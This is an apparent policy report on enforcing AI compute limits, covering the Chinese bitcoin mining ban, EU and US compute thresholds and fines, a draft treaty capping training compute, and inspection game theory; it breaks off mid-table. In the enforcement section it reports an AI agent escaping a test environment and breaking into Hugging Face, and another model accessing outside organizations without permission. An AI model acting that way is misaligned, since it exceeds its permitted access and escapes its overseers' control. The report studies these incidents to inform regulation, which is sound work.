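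Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger. Each machine tries one number after another until it finds one that passes a mathematical test (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, 2025). The winner receives new bitcoin. The combined speed of all the machines is the *hashrate*, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10^18 attempts a second.

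*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs 2021) shows that China's share of the world's bitcoin hashrate was already falling before the ban, from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives later figures from the same research group. China's reported share dropped to practically zero in July and August 2021, jumped to 22.3 percent in September, and was 21.1 percent in January 2022, second only to the US.

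The zero was almost certainly wrong. Miners usually join *pools*, which combine their computing power (hashrate) and share the rewards, and a pool's operator can see the internet address each miner connects from. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that three or four pools sent the researchers a breakdown of their hashrate by country, based on those addresses. The researchers assumed that the rest of the world's miners had the same distribution. The pools represented only 32 to 38 percent of the world's hashrate, and most of them had once been headquartered in China, so the sample may have been biased.

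An internet address can also point to the wrong country. The Cambridge figures gave Germany 3 percent of the world's hashrate and Ireland 2 percent, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. Miners normally have a reason to connect through a nearby server, because delays cost them money, but just after the ban Chinese miners had a much stronger reason to disguise their location. In September, 30 EH/s reappeared in the figures for China within a month, faster than anyone could have built or found secret sites for so many machines. Many of those machines had probably been running there all summer. Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, told The Block that it was unclear how many miners had really unplugged (*New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*).

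Some certainly had. Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, without relying on addresses. It fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, then recovered to 194 EH/s in December, nearly its level before the ban. Because the total was almost the same, the drop in China's share from 46 to 21 percent meant that mining there had fallen by roughly half.

Most of the machines that left China resumed mining elsewhere. Hashrate in the US rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, and Kazakhstan briefly held 18 percent of the world total. The ban reduced mining in China but did not reduce it much worldwide, as one would expect from a rule that applies in only one country.

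The Cambridge series ends in January 2022. More recent figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, and may not be strictly comparable. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) cites Hashrate Index's estimate that China had 14 percent of global mining in late 2025. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) reports that China's share had slipped to 12.2 percent by mid-2026 but still ranked third in the world.

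Underground mining has grown in absolute terms. Its latest share is about 115 EH/s, nearly three times the January 2022 level, although better machines account for some of the increase. At the prices Philpot gives, this mining earns around $1.3 billion a year before costs. With efficient modern machines, it would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, enough to run more than a million H100s.

Five years after the ban, bitcoin miners in China still use as much electricity as a very large AI company. The authorities may well know about much of this mining. Blockhead describes miners using cheap electricity and surplus data-center space in energy-rich provinces such as Xinjiang, where local officials may welcome the customers. Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang has recently been reducing underground capacity, which suggests that officials can find mines when they want to. But low bitcoin prices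 have also led miners around the world to switch off older machines, so not all of the recent decline is due to enforcement.

Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter. Philpot quotes a specialist who says the state runs the overwhelming majority of the machines, while the government cracks down on private miners who draw on the residential grid. An international limit on AI would face the same difficulty wherever the government responsible for finding violators was breaking the limit itself.

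### How mining differs from AI training

Cryptocurrency mining is easier to hide than training a large AI model. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, so a pool can combine thousands of scattered sites that exchange little data. An owner can split a 10-megawatt mine into a hundred 100-kilowatt sites and lose almost nothing. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so dividing 10,000 of them among a hundred buildings would make training much harder.

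On the other hand, mining is easier to measure than AI training. Miners have to publish their solutions to earn anything, so everyone knows how much mining is happening worldwide, even if nobody knows where. A developer training an AI in secret doesn't have to publish anything, so if an AI ban were failing as badly as China's mining ban, inspectors might have no total to check their count of known sites against.

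A ban on dangerous training runs would also need much higher compliance than China's ban on mining. Cutting domestic mining in half achieved a good part of what a government might want if its concern was electricity use. None of the hidden mining machines in China could train an AI model, because they do only one kind of calculation, though the buildings and power connections could serve either purpose.

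The main reason to expect better results from a search for AI data centers is that training runs are hard to split up, but that may change. Koopmanschap and Barten list training methods that need less communication between chips among the trends that will make hidden compute harder to find. If those methods work well enough, a developer could spread a 10,000-chip run over sites of 100 chips that each look like an ordinary office, and the table's row for 100 chips would then apply.

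## Compute thresholds and fines in European and American law

Most developers of large AI models train them openly, under laws that are milder than export controls. The European Union, California and New York each set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which extra legal duties apply. A developer may exceed the threshold by any amount if it assesses the risks, publishes certain documents and reports serious accidents.

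### The duties and the regulators

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical incidents | much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours |
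| Regulator | the European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services (reports), Attorney General (penalties) | new office in the Department of Financial Services, Attorney General (penalties) |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Whistleblowers | secure reporting tool, protection from retaliation | protection for safety staff, anonymous internal channel | general state labor law only |
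| Status | enforceable since August 2, 2026 | in force since January 1, 2026 | takes effect January 1, 2027 |

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's published text, presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable or influential. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Under the assumptions of the first section's example, about 2,900 H100s would complete 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million, and reaching the American threshold would cost ten times as much.

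SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must follow that framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with less revenue have lighter duties and face no fines under the act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied it, and California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law yet.

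New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with text close to California's. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the prohibition.

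### Enforcement in Europe so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI [general-purpose AI] providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office soon faced harder cases from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations without permission. Euronews first reported the investigation in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

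By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the lawyers are right, a developer could run a dangerous model inside its own laboratory for months before most of its duties under the Act began.

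The AI Office's unit for evaluating frontier models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The advocacy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). At an assumed €150,000 per person, that would raise the annual cost from about €5 million to €24 million, which is small compared with the fines the Office can impose. It may be harder to find enough people who can test a frontier model than to pay them.

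The AI Office relies partly on outsiders to find violations. It has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers and a separate channel for companies that build products on those developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Employees are probably the best source on whether a company really ran the tests it described, since satellite images and electricity bills can't show that.

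### Fines and the value of a few months' lead

The European fine grows with the company. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's published text, sets the ceiling at 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover. If a violation gains a company a share *x* of its annual turnover, and the company keeps the gain, the required detection probability is

p ≥ x / 0.03.

Deterring a violation that gains a company 1 percent of its turnover requires a 33 percent chance of detection. If the gain exceeds 3 percent of turnover, no fine under the act can deter the violation.

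If a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover skips a safety step and gains a three-month lead, its sales might rise by 10 percent for that quarter. That would bring in an extra $1.25 billion. At a 40 percent profit margin, the developer would gain $500 million, or 1 percent of annual turnover. If sales rose by 40 percent instead, it would gain $2 billion. The table compares these gains with the smaller savings from neglecting paperwork or tests.

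| What the violator gains | $1 million fine (California, or a first violation in New York) | $3 million fine (repeat violation in New York) | $1.5 billion fine (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 in paperwork | 50% | 17% | 0.03% |
| $5 million in tests | none is high enough | none is high enough | 0.3% |
| $500 million from a lead | none is high enough | none is high enough | 33% |
| $2 billion from a lead | none is high enough | none is high enough | none is high enough |

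The American fines can enforce a duty to publish a document, which costs little, but they fail when obeying the law delays a release. If a developer's framework commits it to holding back a model until certain safeguards are ready, SB 53 makes that commitment binding, but the fine for breaking it is at most $1 million per violation. If the developer gained $500 million by releasing the model early, California would have to prove at least 500 violations to cancel out the gain.

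The European figures are also optimistic, because they assume the maximum fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. If the Commission usually imposed a third of the maximum, deterring the $500 million violation would require a 100% chance of detection.

Fines set as a percentage of turnover work best on conglomerates. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion, by Christoph's calculation, because its advertising revenue counts too. A start-up with no sales could be fined at most €15 million. Safe Superintelligence, which had not sold a product, raised money in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, about two thousand times that fine. It could pay many times the €15 million, so it isn't judgment-proof in the usual sense of being unable to pay, but the law bases the percentage on turnover, which is the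 wrong measure of its size.

### Stop orders, licenses and market access

The AI Office has a stronger sanction than the fine. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Europe supplies a fifth of the $50 billion company's sales, again at a 40 percent profit margin, the company loses about $333 million in profit for each month it is off the European market. After four and a half months it has lost as much as the maximum fine, and the losses continue until it complies.

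A stop order also reduces what the violator gains. If an order ends a three-month lead after one month, the $500 million gain falls to about $167 million, and the detection probability needed for a $1.5 billion fine to deter the violation drops from 33 to 11 percent. A stop order works even against a company that cannot pay the fine. An order that covers only Europe leaves the company's lead elsewhere intact.

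A developer that needs a license can't earn anything from its model until the regulator approves it, whereas one that only risks a fine can sell the model while the regulator gathers evidence. The regulator would almost certainly detect an unlicensed model being sold to millions of customers. But licensing also delays safe models, so a slow regulator could do a lot of damage even if all its decisions were correct.

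Both sanctions are much weaker if the developer never sells the model. A company that uses its best model only for its own research has no sales for the Commission to block, though it can still gain a lead. Regulators may also hesitate to withdraw a model on which thousands of European businesses rely. The threat of withdrawal may therefore be most useful in negotiations. Christoph notes that under the AI Act, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities have settled cases in a similar way for years.

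Three federal proposals would give the US government comparable powers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would add the power to block models but no binding federal safety standards, which could make it hard for developers to know in advance what would get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system by requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which should make violations before release much easier to detect. It would also make developers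 liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers would by then need about a fifth of today's compute for the same capability.

### When developers report themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents publicly. Whether the next company does the same will depend partly on how regulators treat these two.

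Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analyzed the choice between confessing a violation and risking detection in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a violator has a 20 percent chance of being caught and fined $300 million, for an expected sanction of $60 million. If the government offers a fine of $59 million to anyone who confesses, violators will accept because it is slightly less than the expected sanction. But a company deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose about $60 million, so the offer hardly weakens deterrence.

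The government saves money because inspectors don't have to investigate companies that confess. If 10 of 100 companies break the rule and confess, and inspectors visit a fifth of the others at $1 million each, they make 18 visits instead of 20, a modest saving of $2 million. Robert Innes pointed out in 1999 that early confession also gives people a chance to limit the damage. If an AI agent escapes or someone steals a model, a warning on the first day could be worth far more than the $2 million saved on inspections.

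But developers have a financial reason to report incidents only if reporting costs less than staying silent. With a 20 percent chance of discovery, a developer that hides an incident from California expects to lose at most $200,000. Reporting it may bring an investigation and bad headlines, which could easily cost more. In Europe, the $50 billion developer would expect to lose $300 million by staying silent, given the same chance of discovery. American export officials reduced Bosch's penalty for confessing, but Article 101 contains no fixed discount, so a company can't know how much it would save. A large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic might lead other developers to disclose less.

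Developers also report their own training compute, and they can do it almost for free. For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and *D* is the number of units of text in the training data. (For models that run only part of the network at a time, *N* counts only the part in use.) A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion units takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. A developer can check this by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran and how fast.

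A developer close to the threshold has an obvious incentive to report a lower compute figure. In a November 2026 open letter, researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use and test results (summarized in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

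Auditors need not check large companies often. If underreporting saves $5 million in compliance costs and the fine is $1.5 billion, a reliable audit of one developer in 300 is enough to deter it. For a start-up facing only the €15 million maximum, auditors would have to check about one in three. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 percent of turnover for withholding information, but the official text sets the same 3 percent ceiling for false or missing information as for other violations.

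### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, whose records can confirm or contradict the developers' figures. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called such third parties *gatekeepers*, because they can prevent a violation by refusing to help. He thought the law should use them when penalties on the violator aren't enough and when the gatekeeper can detect violations reliably at reasonable cost.

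Cloud companies meet the first condition and part of the second. They are few, and they are rich enough to pay fines that their customers can't. An auditor can also use their billing records to calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute. For example, 2,000 rented H100s running constantly for 50 days can complete at most 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the precision common in training. If the customer rents from no other company, the auditor can conclude that it stayed below the threshold without looking at any code. Bills are less informative when the upper limit is above the threshold, because 10,000 busy chips may be training one model, training twenty small ones or answering users' questions.

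*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies should keep records, verify what customers report and in some cases cut them off. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and to report those training large models with potential uses in cyberattacks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed later that year, would have required similar checks on customers. None of the three laws in the table makes cloud companies report large training runs.

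The biggest developers would be the hardest to monitor this way. Google trains its models in its own data centers, so the gatekeeper and the developer are the same company. Amazon and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic and OpenAI and have also invested billions of dollars in them, so they would lose money on both counts by turning them away. A second cloud company can't make up for weak monitoring by the first if nobody tells it how much computing power the first has already supplied.

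### What counts toward the total

The meaning of a compute threshold depends on which operations count. In the European Commission's published text, Recital 111 counts pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning if they happen before deployment. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that spends a lot of compute generating its own training data could therefore have a larger total under the European rule than under California's. The European text also counts only floating-point operations, whereas California counts integer operations too. This difference would matter if developers switched to chips that use integer operations for training.

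Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute. They said that the known laws relating compute to performance concerned pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, or 14 percent in the largest typical case they knew of. They also pointed out that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so somebody would have to keep recalculating the total.

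Their second reason is weaker now than when they gave it. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for each would be under the European threshold by Heim and Koessler's count but 20 percent over it by the official count. A rule that ignored reinforcement learning would also encourage developers to do more of it. Anthropic fears that a limit on pretraining loss would have the same effect.

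Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a developer if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts the thousands of businesses that make small changes, but a small change may be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

Thresholds on training compute do not count the compute used to run a model, and many current models produce better answers when they use more of it to reason about a question. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold, could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

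### Are thresholds a good filter?

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users, and an outsider can verify it. It also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold exempts most small companies and universities. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the developer needs.

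Mistakes do much less harm under a threshold than under a cap. If a threshold wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork, while a cap would have prevented the model from being built. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious failure, and most critics concentrate on it.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable for a fixed threshold. Small models often outperform large ones released a year or so earlier. Falcon 180B, from 2023, took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by the formula above. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, took a fifth of that and scored higher than Falcon on common tests. Hooker recommended combining thresholds that move with each year's models with other measures of risk. Heim and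 Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, which need only identify models worth a closer look.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it costs money. He contrasts this with American banking law, which imposes extra rules on banks above a certain size. Banks generally want to grow, so few will stay small to avoid the rules. Ball also thinks regulators will have problems whether they raise a compute threshold over time or leave it alone. If they raise it with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, and misses smaller ones that reach the same capability later. If they leave it alone, cheaper compute subjects much of the industry to the rules.

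Lowering the threshold so that it keeps covering the same capability would bring in even more companies. If algorithms and compute per dollar keep improving at the rates in *From AGI to ASI*, a capability that costs $14 million to train today will cost about $700,000 in two years. The AI Office would have to supervise anyone with that much to spend, and its 36 staff would be far outnumbered. Article 51 obliges the Commission to update the threshold, but Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it, for instance if experience shows that models just above it are fairly harmless.

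Ball would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether a developer's further duties should depend on compute at all.

### Companies that adapt to enforcement

In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a firm that can redesign its violation after the regulator catches it, so the regulator has to detect it again. They find that if sanctions are limited, the firm will either comply from the start, break the rule until the regulator catches it once, or keep redesigning forever.

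A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A violation earns a company $20 million a month, the fine is $50 million, and redesigning the violation costs $30 million. If the regulator has a chance *q* of detecting it each month, each version lasts 1/q months on average. Redesigning pays if

20 / q > 30 + 50,

which means whenever *q* is below 25 percent. Between 25 and 40 percent, the company breaks the rule once and stops when caught. Above 40 percent, it never starts, because even the first version earns less than the fine.

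If the regulator doubles its monthly detection rate from 10 to 20 percent, it catches the company about 2.4 times a year instead of 1.2, which looks good in its annual report. But the company still breaks the rule every month, so the harm is the same and the staff have twice as many cases. Jin and colleagues call this congestion instead of deterrence. Spending more on monitoring achieves little until detection is high enough to make redesign unprofitable, and a legislature that increases funding in small steps may give up before then.

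AI can help either the developer or the regulator. If it halves the developer's redesign cost to $15 million, the regulator in the example needs a monthly detection rate of 31 percent instead of 25 percent to stop the cycle. Compute thresholds leave developers plenty of room to redesign. A developer could merge existing models, using a method Ball describes that takes very little compute, or move work from training to run time.

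Jin and colleagues add that false alarms matter as much as detection when people have to review what the software flags. If a system flags 1,000 possible violations a year, of which 100 are real, and staff can review only 200 at random, they will find about 20 real ones. If better software cuts the false alarms from 900 to 100, the same staff can review every case and find all 100 violations.

Developers can use AI to obey rules as well as to evade them. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argue that AI systems will be able to do much of the documenting, monitoring and reporting. They suggest that legislators write some rules now that take effect only once automated tools bring the cost of compliance below a set level. That could answer part of Ball's objection, since a wide threshold does less damage if compliance is cheap.

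Cheaper compliance also makes small fines more effective. If a report costs $500,000 to prepare, California's $1 million fine needs a 50 percent chance of detection to deter a developer from skipping it. If the report costs $100,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. But software can't reduce the cost of delay, so the $500 million is still at stake if a safety framework requires a developer to hold back a model for three months.

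## A proposed treaty capping training compute

The European and American laws let developers train models of any size if they meet certain requirements. A cap would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute. Developers could escape a national cap by moving abroad, so most proposals are international. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed and includes a full treaty text and a commentary. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. They want governments to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet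 exist.

### What the draft forbids

Countries that joined the treaty would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, who would check that the code used only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no approval.

People could keep using existing models, including larger ones, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run at the main limit would cost around a million dollars. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as that limit allows.

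Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked by a fast network, would have to declare them and accept monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume faster, less precise arithmetic than this report's first example does. With the first example's arithmetic, both runs would take about two and a half times as long.

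Large data centers would stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all clusters above the limit, but the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the register of chips.

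### How high to set the cap

Other proposals set much higher caps. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, proposes a ban above 10^27 FLOP and mandatory reporting above 10^25. Andrea Miotti and colleagues use the same two thresholds in *A Narrow Path*, but require a license rather than a report at the lower one. Miotti earlier helped draft *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision was such a ban. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give 10^25 FLOP as an example of a first ceiling, without committing to it.

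| Proposal | Ban above | H100s to reach it in 100 days | Oversight above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 10^25 FLOP (license) |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 10^25 FLOP (reporting) |

Aguirre would also limit finished models to running at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the combined speed of 100,000 H100s at full capacity. Miotti and colleagues set this limit at a tenth of that.

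The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of 1,000. If algorithms improve threefold a year, in about 6.3 years a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a model as capable as a run of 10^27 does now. If they improve tenfold a year, this will take three years. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes and they wanted a margin for better algorithms. Algorithmic progress has already used up some of that margin. At threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 is equivalent to one of about 4 × 10^24 in August 2025, the date of the models they used for comparison.

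A cap that starts high must therefore come down later. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a new model trained with less compute matches an older one on a broad set of tests. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it, so either country could protect its own training runs by refusing.

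### Tracking new chips and finding old ones

New AI chips pass through very few factories. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and also dominates the packaging step that joins them to the memory. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips.

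Inspectors could stay at those plants permanently. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors stay at former missile factories for 13 years, weigh the vehicles coming out and x-ray some of them.

Inspectors could also compare one factory's records with another's, much as nuclear inspectors compare the uranium that enters a plant with what leaves it. An H100 contains five working stacks of memory. If a packaging plant receives a million stacks and declares 180,000 finished H100s, it has 100,000 stacks to account for, enough for another 20,000 chips. Some of those stacks will have been defective, so inspectors would ask to see the scrap. To hide the chips, the plant and its memory supplier would both have to falsify their records.

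Chips that buyers already own may have passed through several resellers since leaving the factory. Peter Barnett points out that smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record, and that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before it starts. Military data centers are also a problem because a country may refuse to let a rival's inspectors in even if it has nothing to hide.

If inspectors can't track a factory's output, the treaty requires the factory to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback feasible because there are so few plants. No similar fallback exists for chips in unknown buildings. They expect factory controls to weaken only if the cap falls so far that simpler chips from small, secret plants would be enough to exceed it. China's growing chip industry is a more immediate difficulty, because inspectors would need access from the Chinese government,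 which they would also suspect of cheating.

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not remove the chips already hidden. Suppose a tenth of them wear out every year while algorithms improve threefold. Each year, the remaining hidden chips could then do 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as much useful training as the year before. The hidden stock becomes less dangerous only if algorithms improve by less than about 11 percent a year, which is far below every estimate in this report. This is one reason the draft also restricts research, as the next section explains.

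### Monitoring declared sites

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are but need to find out what the chips are doing. The draft lists tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, logs of every job, and reruns of some jobs to check the results against the log. If these checks aren't good enough, the owner must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

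A violator at a large site needs only a sliver of its capacity. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s can complete 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, which is 0.32 percent of a year's work. Suppose the operator disguises that training as ordinary jobs, all of equal size, and inspectors repeat *n* jobs chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − 0.0032)^n.

Repeating 90 jobs gives a 25 percent chance, and repeating about 935 gives 95 percent. If the site logs 100,000 jobs a year, even the larger sample is under 1 percent of them.

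Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring declared chips remains effective as caps fall, because inspectors still watch the same chips in the same buildings. That is mostly right, although sampling becomes more expensive. With a cap of 10^23 FLOP, the violator needs a tenth as much of the site's capacity, so inspectors must repeat ten times as many jobs for the same chance of detection. They can pay for the extra computing, but more money can't help them find hidden sites once a small data center looks like any other building.

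Some of the checks are getting weaker. Slow network cables have been a promising way to prevent training while still letting existing models run, because chips that train together exchange far more data. But Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models well with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, since much of the work is running the model on practice problems, which resembles serving customers.

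Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues that current chips contain the security features needed for a first version of remote monitoring, and that only a few large companies would need to cooperate with verification. Scher and colleagues think a government could defeat those features, and cite an estimate that better ones would take two to five years to develop. Both may be right, because features that stop a company from cheating may not stop an intelligence agency. A treaty between rival states therefore needs inspectors on site until chips can resist tampering by a government.

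### The inspection game

Inspectors can't search every suspicious building at once, and a state that knows which buildings they will skip can cheat in those. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation modeled arms-control inspections. In the simplest version, a state decides whether to violate the treaty while an inspector decides whether to inspect, and neither knows the other's choice.

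The state gains *g* from an undetected violation and loses *s* from a detected one. An undetected violation harms the inspector's side by *h*. An inspection costs *k*, which is less than *h*, and always detects a violation in time to prevent that harm. Each cell gives the state's result first.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −s, −k | g, −h |
| Comply | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the state always complies, the inspector saves money by staying home, and then the state does better by cheating. Each side must therefore choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. If the inspector inspects with probability *q*, a state that violates expects (1 − q)g − qs. Setting this equal to zero, the payoff from complying, gives

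q = g / (g + s).

This is the required detection probability from the first section, for a violator who loses the gain when caught. A state that would gain $20 billion from a secret training run and lose $60 billion if caught is indifferent between complying and violating when q is 20/80, or 25 percent.

The state's probability of violating, *v*, must likewise leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Inspecting costs *k* and not inspecting costs *vh* on average, so *v* = *k* / *h*. If an inspection costs $10 million and an undetected violation does $100 billion of harm, the state cheats with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

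The sanction does not appear in that last formula. If it triples to $180 billion, the inspector needs to inspect only 10 percent of the time, and the state cheats as often as before. George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1990, arguing that heavier penalties may have no effect on crime because the police respond by enforcing the law less. The result depends on the inspector deciding anew each time. Michael Maschler had shown in the 1960s that an inspector who announces a rate in advance and sticks to it does better. At an announced rate of 26 percent, the state in the example never cheats. A treaty should therefore fix a minimum number of inspections, because officials who find nothing year after year will be tempted to stop inspecting.

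The draft caps challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that another country suspects, at 20 a year in any one country. If one of the suspicious sites is a secret data center and inspectors choose at random, the sanction needed to deter the $20 billion violation rises quickly with the number of suspicious sites.

| Suspicious sites | Chance that 20 visits include the right one | Sanction needed |
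|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | $20 billion |
| 80 | 25% | $60 billion |
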